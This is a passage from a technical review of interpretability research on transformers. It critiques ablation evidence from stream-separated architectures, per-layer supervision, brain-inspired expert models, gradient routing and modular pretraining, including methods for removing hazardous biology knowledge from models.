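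The channels are less separate than these names suggest. Every configuration uses dense mixing to compute attention patterns, so each head's pattern depends on all the channels. Kerce and Fox recommend a configuration with Kronecker mixing in attention, but its feed-forward blocks are still dense. Normalising each channel separately inside the layers removes one source of interaction, but all the channels share the final normalisation. Ablating a head can therefore still amplify everything else at the output, as Rushing and Nanda found in standard models.

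The weights in the trained model's Kronecker tables were close to 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the last. One head received strong input from several heads and sent its output widely.

Sorensen, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)*, also found hubs in a language model with many streams per token and a form of attention that sets how much each stream takes from the others. Their smallest model matched GPT-2's training loss with about half the parameters, but took seven times as long to train. They counted a connection as significant if its weight exceeded 0.10, and found that routing became sparser as they added streams. Some of this sparsity follows from the threshold, because the weights coming into a stream sum to 1, so at most nine can exceed 0.10 however many streams there are. Routing tables of either kind also don't show what the transferred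 information does, which is the reason for running ablations.

Kerce and Fox tried a different perturbation they call attention amplification. They multiplied attention scores by up to 16, without retraining, so that each head took most of its content from a single token. Loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing. They interpret this tolerance as evidence that the models learn discrete procedures for selecting tokens. But the dense model tolerated amplification nearly as well as the Kronecker model, so the result provides little support for separating the channels.

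They suggest that Kronecker mixing performs best because heads can compensate for one another's poor selections through the mixing table, whereas independent heads cannot. They did not test this by removing heads. If they are right, the design they recommend still allows the compensation that makes ablations hard to interpret.

### What separation costs

| Change to the model | Loss (nats) | Increase |
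|---|---|---|
| Dense to Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.42 → 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Dense to independent mixing in attention | 2.42 → 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Dense to independent mixing in attention and feed-forward blocks | 2.42 → 2.62 | about 8% |
| One stream to two | 2.58 → 2.67 | 3.5% |
| One stream to two, with the token stream frozen | 2.58 → 2.66 | 3.1% |

Expressing these increases in loss as percentages makes them look smaller than they are. A rise of 0.06 nats means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability, and a rise of 0.20 nats means about 18% less.

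The headline 2.5% increase in loss also excludes the increase from using separate streams. Kerce and Fox describe their dense baseline as standard transformer behaviour, but in the mixing comparison it already has two streams. The single-stream comparison, in the last two rows, uses different training and a different vocabulary. If the two increases simply add, the recommended model's loss would be about 6% above that of a standard transformer.

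*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) compares a standard transformer with three modified versions, all trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Freezing the token stream raised the loss by 1.6%. Adding independent mixing in attention brought the increase to 5.2%, and adding it in the feed-forward blocks brought it to 16%. These changes also reduced the parameter count from 22.2 million to 13.4 million, so lost capacity could explain part of the rise.

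Separating the streams need not worsen performance. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) observe that a transformer uses its activity at each token both to predict the next token and to store information for later ones. They added an extra step after each token, so that one step stores information and the other makes the prediction. Later tokens can attend to the prediction step's activity only within a window of 64 tokens. In models from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this design lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats compared with standard transformers with the same number of parameters. In most of the models, the extra steps nearly doubled the computation needed to process a long text.

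The extra computation alone could have produced the gain, so Monea and colleagues trained another version with the same extra step, in which that step did both jobs. The separated model beat it by about 0.02 nats at every size. This comparison isolates the effect of separation on performance, but ablation studies of separated streams have no equally good control.

### Removing a whole stream

Kerce and Fox tested how their streams divide the work by removing one at a time from a trained model with Kronecker mixing. The intact model had a loss of 2.85. As mentioned earlier, zeroing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, to 3.89. Using random tokens instead of zeros raised it by 28%. Zeroing the context stream raised it by only 9.5%, to 3.12. They conclude that this confirms functional separation, with the token stream carrying essential content and the context stream refining it.

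The results establish that the model uses both streams, but not that the streams have different functions, because Kerce and Fox measured only the overall loss. Two streams that each held a mixture of every kind of information, in unequal amounts, could produce the same results. Showing separate functions would require at least two tasks, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text and supplying a fact that the text doesn't mention. If removing the token stream mainly harmed the first task and removing the context stream mainly harmed the second, the streams would show a double dissociation of the kind that Saha and colleagues looked for in recurrent networks.

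The design also makes some of the asymmetry inevitable. Text enters the model only through the token stream, since the context stream starts at zero and receives only what feed-forward blocks compute from the sum. If Kerce and Fox had zeroed the token stream from the first layer onwards, the model would have been predicting tokens without seeing any text. A loss of 3.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 49 for the correct token, which is probably too good for blind guessing among thousands of possible tokens. They do not specify the layer, but they may have removed the stream near the end, after the context stream had received information from it. In that case, the test mainly measures how much each stream adds directly to the final scores.

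A standard transformer would be an easy control. Its residual stream is also a sum, so an experimenter could total the contributions of the embedding and the attention heads, total those of the feed-forward blocks, and subtract either total. Kerce and Fox trained a single-stream model but report no such ablation. An ordinary model might well show the same pattern, with a large loss from removing the first total and a smaller one from removing the second.

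### Suppressing heads in separated and standard models

The TinyStories experiment included ablations of a standard transformer. Kerce and Fox wrote pairs of sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", with the nouns in either order. A model that interprets the pronoun correctly should link "it" to the key in both versions. They identified recency heads, whose attention to the correct noun depended strongly on whether it came first or last. They then suppressed those heads and measured how much more the pronoun still attended to the tool (here, the key) than to the container (the box), averaged over 58 prompts. If separate heads handled position and meaning, this preference should remain.

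They express the damage as Cohen's $d$, the change in the average preference divided by its standard deviation. Their preferred model, Late Fusion, has a frozen token stream, independent mixing in attention, and dense feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Recency heads suppressed | Preference for the tool | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 7 | 0.0058 → 0.0008 | −0.158 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | not given in figures | −0.298 |
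| Fully independent mixing | 5 | 0.0201 → 0.0068 | −0.672 |

Late Fusion's figure was −0.158, compared with −0.298 for the standard transformer and −0.672 for the model with fully independent mixing, which is the most separated of all. Damage was therefore lowest with partial separation and highest with the most separation. Late Fusion's advantage over the standard transformer was a factor of about two. The abstract's comparison implies a factor of about four because it uses the −0.672 figure, which it attributes to "entangled baselines".

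Even that advantage depends on the choice of measure. Late Fusion lost 86% of its preference for the tool, and the fully independent model lost 66%. Late Fusion's $d$ is small because its preference was tiny before any ablation, compared with the variation between prompts. Attention from the pronoun to the tool was then only about half a percentage point higher than to the container. Kerce and Fox maintain that the model's handling of meaning survived intact, but this is hard to reconcile with how little of the preference remained. They also measured where heads attend, which may differ from what the model predicts.

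Late Fusion differs from the standard transformer in having both a frozen token stream and independent attention heads. The fourth model, which has a frozen stream and dense mixing, could have distinguished their effects, but Kerce and Fox give no ablation results for it. They do report that it developed no specialisation, so if Late Fusion does have an advantage, the independent heads are probably necessary for it.

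They also argue that specialised heads are easier to find in Late Fusion. Its best head attended most to the correct noun in 48.3% of cases, and its five best heads were all in the fourth and fifth of the six layers. Heads at the same five positions in the standard transformer scored only 5% to 13%, but that comparison means little because head numbering is arbitrary and separately trained models can develop the same function in different places. The standard transformer's own best head scored 46.9%. Late Fusion had 12 heads that scored above 30%, against 7 in the standard model. Having more heads that can do the same job could mean more backups, which would make removing any one of them less informative.

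### Training every layer to predict

Kerce then tried to expose the roles of heads by changing how the model learns. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained a model with six layers and six heads per layer to predict the next token from every layer, not only from the last. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(z^{(L-1)}, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-2} w_\ell\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(z^{(\ell)}, y\big), \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\ell+1}{L}.$$

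Here $y$ is the correct next token, $z^{(\ell)}$ is the set of scores obtained by applying the model's final output step to layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The model has $L = 6$ layers, numbered from 0, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The weights on the first five layers run from 1/6 to 5/6 and add up to 2.5, so after multiplying by $\lambda$, the extra losses together have a quarter of the weight of the final loss.

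The rationale is that ordinary training allows a layer to do only part of a computation that later layers finish, and several layers can end up doing similar things. Requiring each layer to improve the prediction itself should reduce this duplication. Kerce also gave each head a gate that can reduce the head's output to almost nothing when that output isn't needed.

The control has the same frozen token stream, gates, training data and settings, but learns only from the last layer's predictions. Kerce found that 26% of predictions had settled on the final answer by the second layer with per-layer supervision, compared with 5% in the control. Per-layer supervision trains the model almost directly to do this. An early layer in the control might also already contain the answer in a form that the output step cannot read.

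For the ablations, Kerce chose heads according to their attention patterns. Entity heads attend to mentions of people and things, and anchor heads attend to words that mark sentence structure. Kerce zeroed the output of two heads at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{correct}) - P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{correct}).$$

Two of the three tasks were to reproduce a word's capitalisation from the context and to choose a pronoun of the right gender. The third used Winograd schemas, in which general knowledge determines what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

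| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Supervised model | Control | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger. Kerce also scaled the entity heads' output from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength. Capitalisation changed smoothly in both models, but over a range about four times as wide in the model with per-layer supervision. A smooth response is better evidence of a causal role than a single ablation, because an abnormal value at zero is less likely to explain the whole curve.

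### Whether the larger effects hold up

Both models have the same architecture, so the comparison isolates the training signal and cannot reveal what separate streams contribute. The streams may not even have been separate in any meaningful sense. The equations in Kerce's appendix have heads copying content from the sum of the two streams. With a frozen token stream and every block reading the sum, the model's total follows the same update rule as an ordinary residual stream:

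$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big) + \text{FFN}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big).$$

In the earlier papers, heads copy only from the token stream, so the appendix may have left out that detail. But as written, it describes two standard transformers with gated heads.

The ratio of 23 is the least reliable of the three. The supervised model's average effect on the Winograd cases was +1.15% (95% confidence interval −0.38% to 3.12%), and the control's was +0.05% (−0.12% to 0.23%). Both intervals include zero, so neither average is reliably different from zero, and dividing one by the other gives an almost arbitrary number. If the control's true average were 0.23%, the ratio would be 5, and if it were slightly below zero, the ratio would be negative. The positive sign also means that removing the heads slightly improved the answers, so the result could not show that the heads are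 needed for the task.

The paper's table and heatmap give different figures for the capitalisation ablation. The table shows changes of −11.4% for the supervised model and −2.1% for the control, while the heatmap shows −2.7% and −0.7%. The supervised model's effect is therefore 5.4 times the control's in the table but 3.9 times in the heatmap. One set could be relative changes and the other percentage points, which would fit if the models initially gave the correct answer probabilities of about 24% and 33%. But Kerce defines the effect as a simple difference in probability, and the table and heatmap agree on the gender and Winograd figures. The capitalisation test also has only eight cases, so one or two unusual examples could shift the average considerably.

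The heatmap gives the following effects for each pair of heads.

| Heads removed | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, entity | −2.7% | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Supervised model, anchor | not given | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| Control, entity | −0.7% | −3.3% | 0.0% |
| Control, anchor | not given | −0.3% | +0.3% |

Removing the control's entity heads had the largest effect in this table, lowering the probability of the right gender by 3.3 percentage points. The reported ratio of 6.7 for gender compares the anchor heads in both models. If we instead compare the most influential pair of heads in each model, the control's effect is about 1.7 times as large as the supervised model's.

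Kerce interprets the −3.3% as a sign of entanglement, since entity heads should not affect gender. But the label "entity" describes where the heads attend, and Kerce applied it to the same head positions in both models. As with the coreference heads, there is little reason to expect heads at the same position to have the same function in both. The control's pair looks fairly specialised in gender, because it harmed capitalisation only about a fifth as much as gender. It would pass Salomone and colleagues' test, which requires the worst off-target effect to be at most a third of the intended one. The supervised model's entity heads were more selective, with an off-target effect of about 7%, but these comparisons rest on 8 and 16 cases. Kerce also writes that the supervised model's anchor heads have little effect on capitalisation, but the heatmap does not document this.

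All the ablated heads are in the last of the six layers, so no later head can compensate for their removal. Only that layer's feed-forward block and the final normalisation come after them. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers respond to ablations, so some repair is still possible. However, the control's small effects could also mean that these heads contribute little, or that other heads in the same layer perform the same function. Kerce attributes the small effects to self-repair without comparing each head's direct contribution with the total change after its removal. That comparison would be simple in the last layer, and ablating heads in earlier layers would test whether later heads compensate.

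Kerce puts more weight on the variation between cases than on the averages. On the 50 Winograd cases, the standard deviation of the effect was 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control. Kerce argues that a head with a specific function should matter a great deal for some sentences and not at all for others. If it helps with some and interferes with others, the average effect can be near zero even though the head is important. In a model that compensates for damage, the effect should be close to zero in every case, as it was in the control.

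The tenfold difference in spread is a better argument than the ratio of averages, and over 50 cases it is unlikely to be chance. It shows that the supervised model is more sensitive to losing these heads, but that sensitivity can have other causes. The heads might have larger outputs in the supervised model, or zeroing them might push the model further from its normal range of activity. The supervised model's confidence interval also extends further above the average than below it, which suggests that a few sentences with large improvements account for much of the spread.

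If the spread reflects exposed structure, it should be possible to predict which sentences will be affected. Kerce writes that features based on attention patterns and the depth at which predictions settle can be used to predict which tokens are sensitive to ablation, but gives no measure of how well this works. A convincing test would be to predict the effect on new sentences, or to check that sensitive sentences stay sensitive when reworded.

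Kerce acknowledges four limitations. The experiments cover only one family of architectures, and the control is already more constrained than a standard transformer. The models are small, and larger ones may compensate in more sophisticated ways. The training text is simpler and more orderly than web text. Kerce also did not compare the approach with sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break a model's activity down into interpretable features. In discussing safety, Kerce adds that redundancy may make a model more robust, so exposing its parts to ablation could make it less so.

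### Varying the streams and the supervision separately

*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) distinguishes the effect of separate streams from that of per-layer supervision by comparing models with both, either one alone, or neither. All the models had the same vocabulary and number of parameters. The experiment measured steering rather than ablation. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. It works poorly when a change intended to favour one word also makes unrelated words more likely.

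How far this happens depends on the matrix

$$H(\lambda) = \text{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda],$$

where $\lambda$ is the model's internal activity and $\gamma$ is the list of numbers that represents a possible next token at the output. The matrix describes how the predictions respond to small changes in activity, and its effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which such changes matter. In the middle layers of standard transformers, the effective rank was about 8 out of 516. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without per-layer supervision. Supervision also helped, but less.

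Separate streams therefore had the larger effect here, which the comparison between Kerce's supervised model and its control could not have shown. The result may not carry over to ablation, because steering adjusts a model whose parts all still work, whereas ablation removes a part and the others may compensate. An ablation study of the same four models could test this. If separate streams make ablations clearer, removing heads from the early layers should have more selective effects in both models with separate streams, whether or not every layer learned to predict.

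## Modules that are assigned a role during training

A designer can also choose a module's job in advance and train the module to do it. They can assign the job through labelled examples, a rule about which weights can learn from which text, or a small program that the network has to imitate. Ablating such a module usually impairs roughly the job it was assigned. But the training was meant to produce this result, so the result is weaker evidence about how the network works than it would be in a network trained without assigned roles.

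### Four experts modelled on brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) turned small pretrained language models into models with four experts per layer. Each expert is a copy of the whole layer, with its own attention heads and feed-forward block, and a router sends each token to one expert. The experts correspond to four networks in the human brain. The language expert handles words and grammar, the logic expert handles hard problems, and the social expert handles other people's thoughts and feelings. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember events or imagine future ones.

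Training has three stages. The first trains only the experts, using 3,055 worked answers: 1,027 on mathematics, logic and physics, 1,028 on social reasoning and 1,000 on world knowledge. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, assigned each phrase in these answers to one of the experts, so a single answer can train several of them. The second stage freezes the experts and trains the router on the same examples. The third trains the whole model on a large general collection of instructions, without labels. Nothing in this stage forces the experts to keep their roles, but the routing barely changed in the one-billion-parameter model.

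Arithmetic questions went mainly to the logic expert, and questions about feelings to the social expert. This test was not very independent of the labelling, because GPT-5 wrote the questions from the same descriptions of the brain networks that GPT-4o had used to assign the labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study, which gives better evidence that the roles extend beyond the labelled examples. Ratings for mental states correlated most strongly with use of the social expert, and ratings for places and physical objects with use of the world expert.

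The ablation results mostly matched the experts' labels. Removing the logic expert caused large drops in scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva Math, while removing the language expert hurt most tasks. On two broader benchmarks, MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

Removing the social expert slightly improved the mathematics scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant expert can interfere with a relevant one. Since each token goes to a single expert, the social expert's tokens presumably go to other experts once it is removed, so the gain may mean that the router had been sending some tokens to the wrong expert. The gains on MMLU and BBH are harder to interpret because the researchers report the best score on each group of questions with either one expert or none removed. That score cannot be lower than the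 intact model's, and picking the best of several scores will often make it higher by chance.

They also trained a version with the same four copies per layer but no assigned roles. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of this version, the labelled version and an ordinary dense model.

| Model | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
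| 1 billion, experts without roles | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 billion, experts with roles | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| 3 billion, dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| 3 billion, experts without roles | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| 3 billion, experts with roles | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Assigning roles recovered most of the mathematics performance lost by splitting the model, although the larger dense model still scored higher on all four benchmarks. The version without roles would also be the right control for the ablations. If removing one of its experts did equally selective damage, assigning roles would have contributed little to the ablations beyond naming the experts.

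Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of separation. When the experts in a layer shared their attention heads and had only their own feed-forward blocks, the same training produced the intended routing in a one-billion-parameter Llama model but failed in the three-billion version and in a different model with 1.7 billion parameters. Labels alone were therefore not enough at the larger sizes, where specialisation appeared reliably only with separate attention. However, the comparison measures routing rather than the effects of ablation, and separate attention also gives each expert more parameters.

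AlKhamissi and colleagues then used localisers, a method from neuroscience that compares activity on two sets of stimuli, such as sentences and strings of non-words, to find the units that respond more to one set. They marked the most selective 10% of units in the whole model and counted how many were in each expert. The localiser for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, largely failed to pick out the social expert, though it did better in the larger model. They attribute this to the localiser, which may not find such units reliably. That may be right, but the localiser provides little check on an expert's label if matches are counted as support and mismatches are blamed on the localiser.

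### Controlling which weights learn

Instead of routing tokens, a designer can route what the network learns from them. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which describes how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by masks that depend on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

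Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a unit's output, and the sum covers every unit $u$ that takes it as input. Setting all the masks $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the error signal from passing back along the corresponding connection. The network still uses all its parts to make the prediction.

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, that both receive an input of 1. A multiplies it by 0.2 and B by 0.3, and the network adds the results, each with an output weight of 1, to give 0.5. The training example is about biology and its target is 1.5, so the error (output minus target) is −1. The loss is half the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, one ordinary update raises each input weight by 0.1 and each output weight by a tenth of its neuron's activity. To store knowledge of biology in A, the designer blocks the gradient that reaches B.

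| Update | A's weights (in, out) | B's weights (in, out) | Output | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary | 0.3, 1.02 | 0.4, 1.03 | 0.718 | 0.412 |
| Gradient routing | 0.3, 1.02 | 0.3, 1.03 | 0.615 | 0.309 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.3, 1.02 | 0.3, 1 | 0.606 | 0.3 |

After an ordinary update, much of what the network learned survives the removal of A. With gradient routing, almost none of it does, but B's output weight still grows slightly, because blocking the gradient at B's activity does not protect the weight that comes after it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevent this growth with selective gradient masking, which sets the gradients of all B's weights to zero. Removing A then leaves the network exactly as it was before the update.

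Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. To check whether the second half also held information about 0 to 4, they trained a new decoder on that half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is stronger evidence of separation than showing that the original decoder ignores the information, because the new decoder was trained to use whatever information the second half contained.

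Cloud and colleagues also routed the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter language model. The output tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and it is useful when labels are incomplete. In the two-neuron example, once A supplies the missing 1.2, an unlabelled biology example produces no error, so B does not learn from it. But absorption can also give a module a wider role than its label suggests, and removing the California module might well damage the model's knowledge of Oregon.

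Absorption depends on the module being active when the network reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which sends labelled stories about forests to one expert and everything else to another. Unless every forest story was labelled, the general expert learned from the unlabelled ones, so removing the forest expert did not remove the network's ability to handle forest stories. Ablation was therefore less informative with DEMix, even though it separates the modules more strictly.

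The same approach can assign behaviours, as well as knowledge, to particular modules. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and updated one of two experts depending on which object the agent reached. Labels were available in only some episodes. With labels for 5% of squares, the diamond expert alone performed about as well as other methods with six times as many labels.

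### Removing knowledge without wider damage

Cloud and colleagues' experiment on their largest language model, which has 0.7 billion parameters, shows why off-target effects matter. They routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then removed those neurons.

| Text | Rise in loss after ablation | Rise after further training |
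|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the ablation, the loss had risen more on general text than on virology. The model was then trained for 32 steps on general text and 20 steps on two virology documents, after which the off-target effect fell to 18% of the intended one. A plausible explanation is that removing the neurons disrupted the whole model, which could then adapt to their absence faster than it could relearn virology. However, the ablation alone did not show that the model had a virology module. Applying the same ablation and retraining to a model trained without routing would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the routing and how much from retraining mainly on general text.

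Gradient routing also hurt general performance in a smaller model trained on children's stories. One of the researchers conceded in the comments on the LessWrong post *Gradient Routing* that it hurt performance "a lot", and said that masking parameters instead of activity could work much better.

Shilov and colleagues' method also trains the model to work without the module, by setting the module to zero on text that definitely lacks the target knowledge. The final ablation then puts the model in a state it was trained to handle, which removes much of the spoofing that Li and Janson warn about. The clean result is therefore partly due to training for this particular ablation, and a different one, such as resampling the module's activity, might give a less clean result.

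One study trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with one module meant to hold Spanish, and measured how much Spanish the rest of the model learned. It left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, removed the module after training, and estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to do equally well. In one run, the rest of the model had learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The leakage is the ratio of these two counts, $965{,}000 / 144{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 while up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

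A large loss after ablation can also overstate how much the ablation removed. If a model has only become less likely to output Spanish words, it will score badly on Spanish even if it retains what it learned about the language. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a fixed adjustment to each token's score before they measured the loss.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed its biology module, and retrained it on a mixture of biology and other text. The model took 350 steps to regain its original level in biology. A model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects also took 350, while a model treated with RMU, which corrupts a trained model's representations of a topic, took only 50. The slow relearning is good evidence that the knowledge was gone. Training with modules took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general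 performance.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several modules at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Every feed-forward block has a large core and a small additional module for each special subject. The label on the training text, rather than a learned router, determines which modules are active and which weights are updated. While training on general text, the researchers occasionally switch on a random module so that the model works well in any configuration.

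The experiments used a separate model trained without the subject for comparison, which is a better control than the intact model alone. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. Training a model on filtered data and then adding small sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, for each subject is simpler and also came close. However, the adapters interfered with one another when all were active, whereas the built-in modules combined well. The built-in modules also isolated the subjects better than either adapters or filtering when half of the text had no label. Larger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects, even when they had never been trained on them, presumably because general knowledge helps with these subjects too,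 so even a perfect ablation may leave some ability.

Assigning a role after pretraining is harder, because the knowledge is already spread out. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, add new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model and try to move hazardous knowledge into them. They start with copies of the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does:

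$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

where the two frequencies are how often the router selects expert $i$ on each kind of text. Choosing experts by the first frequency alone would tend to pick those that are busy on everything. During training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of Jin and colleagues' models, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed accuracy on MMLU by less than 3 points. But they report that some of the knowledge stays in the original experts and in weights that the relocation never updates, such as those in attention, so they apply a light version of RMU to what remains. The public model's final score of 32.4% on hazardous biology reflects both the removal and RMU, which makes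 the new experts appear to have held more of the knowledge than they did. After further training on 250 million tokens, that score rose to 42.8%, while the best competing method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

### Training a network to pass patching tests

Gradient routing determines where a network learns something but not how the network computes with it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, assign that as well, with a method called interchange intervention training. The researcher writes a small causal model, which is a program with named intermediate steps, and assigns each step to a group of neurons. During training, the researcher applies activation patching to those neurons, and the network has to give the answer that the program would give after the same swap. The loss is

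$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big).$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the program, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, and $\Pi(V)$ is the group of neurons assigned to step $V$. $\text{IntInv}$ is the output on input $b$ when step $V$ takes the value it would have on input $s$.

Their small example computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are 1. Neuron 1 should stand for the first input and neuron 2 for the second:

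$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and the answer is true if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The network gets all four possible inputs right. Now run it on (0, 1) and patch in neuron 1's activity from (1, 0). In the program, both steps are now true, so the answer should be true. In the network, $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so the answer is false. Of the 32 possible patches, 6 fail in this way, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%.

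One training step on this failure raises the 0.45 to 0.501 and the 0.5 to 0.551, and slightly changes the output weights and threshold. All 32 patches then succeed. But the two weights of 0.05 do not change, so neuron 1 still depends slightly on the second input. This dependence is too small to change any true-or-false answer, so a test that counts only right answers cannot detect it.

Geiger and colleagues also tried larger networks. In one task, the network receives four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should report. The test placed digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

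| Training | Correct answers | Correct after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Extra examples made by swapping images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Swapping the input images worked nearly as well as swapping activity inside the network. However, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training on extra examples produced perfect answers but very low accuracy after patching, which shows that a network can always answer correctly without having the assigned structure. Interchange intervention training achieved nearly 100% accuracy both with and without patching.

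### Discovery or confirmation

If researchers train a module to specialise in biology, and ablating it worsens the model's performance on biology, the result mostly confirms that the training worked. It does not show that biology is a natural unit of the model's knowledge, or that a model trained without labels would keep it in one place. By contrast, Salomone and colleagues found Arabic in experts that nobody had assigned it to.

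Roland and colleagues' smallest experiment shows that the choice of label may matter little. The training data consisted of children's stories with 48 topic labels, such as "Aliens". They gave modules to four of the topics, and removing a topic's module removed the topic almost as cleanly as leaving it out of the training data. This does not show that language models have a natural faculty for each kind of children's story. Similarly, the successful ablations of the four cognitive experts do not show that language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge are the right divisions. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their approach could use any meaningful division.

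The same objection applies more strongly to interchange intervention training, because the network is trained on the same test that is used to show it has the right structure. The researcher also chooses the neurons. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), a later application of the method, reports that different assignments can give different results.

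Confirming a module's assigned role is still informative, because the assignment can fail. The social expert failed its localiser test, and shared attention prevented the larger models from specialising. Geiger and colleagues' digit network learned its assigned steps only in an early layer, with each group of neurons directly above the matching image. On a navigation task, their method reached only 5% accuracy after patching when the test required movement in a new direction. These failures provide some information about what the networks could easily learn.

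Training can also produce structure that the labels did not specify. In the models with four cognitive experts, early layers sent most tokens to the language expert whatever the subject, and later layers sent them to the other experts. The labels applied to phrases and did not distinguish between layers, so this division by depth is closer to a discovery than to an assigned role. The labels also did not specify the spread from "California" to neighbouring states.

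Discovery is unnecessary for some purposes. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few properties that matter for safety could be enough, without understanding the whole network. Someone who wants to release a model that lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses needs the module to contain all of that knowledge and little else, regardless of who chose the module's label. The evidence must then show that the module contains all the relevant knowledge, not just that it does its assigned job.

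### Checking that the assignment is complete

Finding off-target effects requires testing everything the model is supposed to keep, before any retraining. Cloud and colleagues' virology result would look much more selective if they had reported only the losses after retraining. Finding off-target effects also requires a comparison with modules of the same size and training that have no assigned role. A model trained from scratch without the removed subject gives a fair estimate of how much harm is unavoidable. If that model is also worse at general biology, the same decline after ablation is not a fault of the module.

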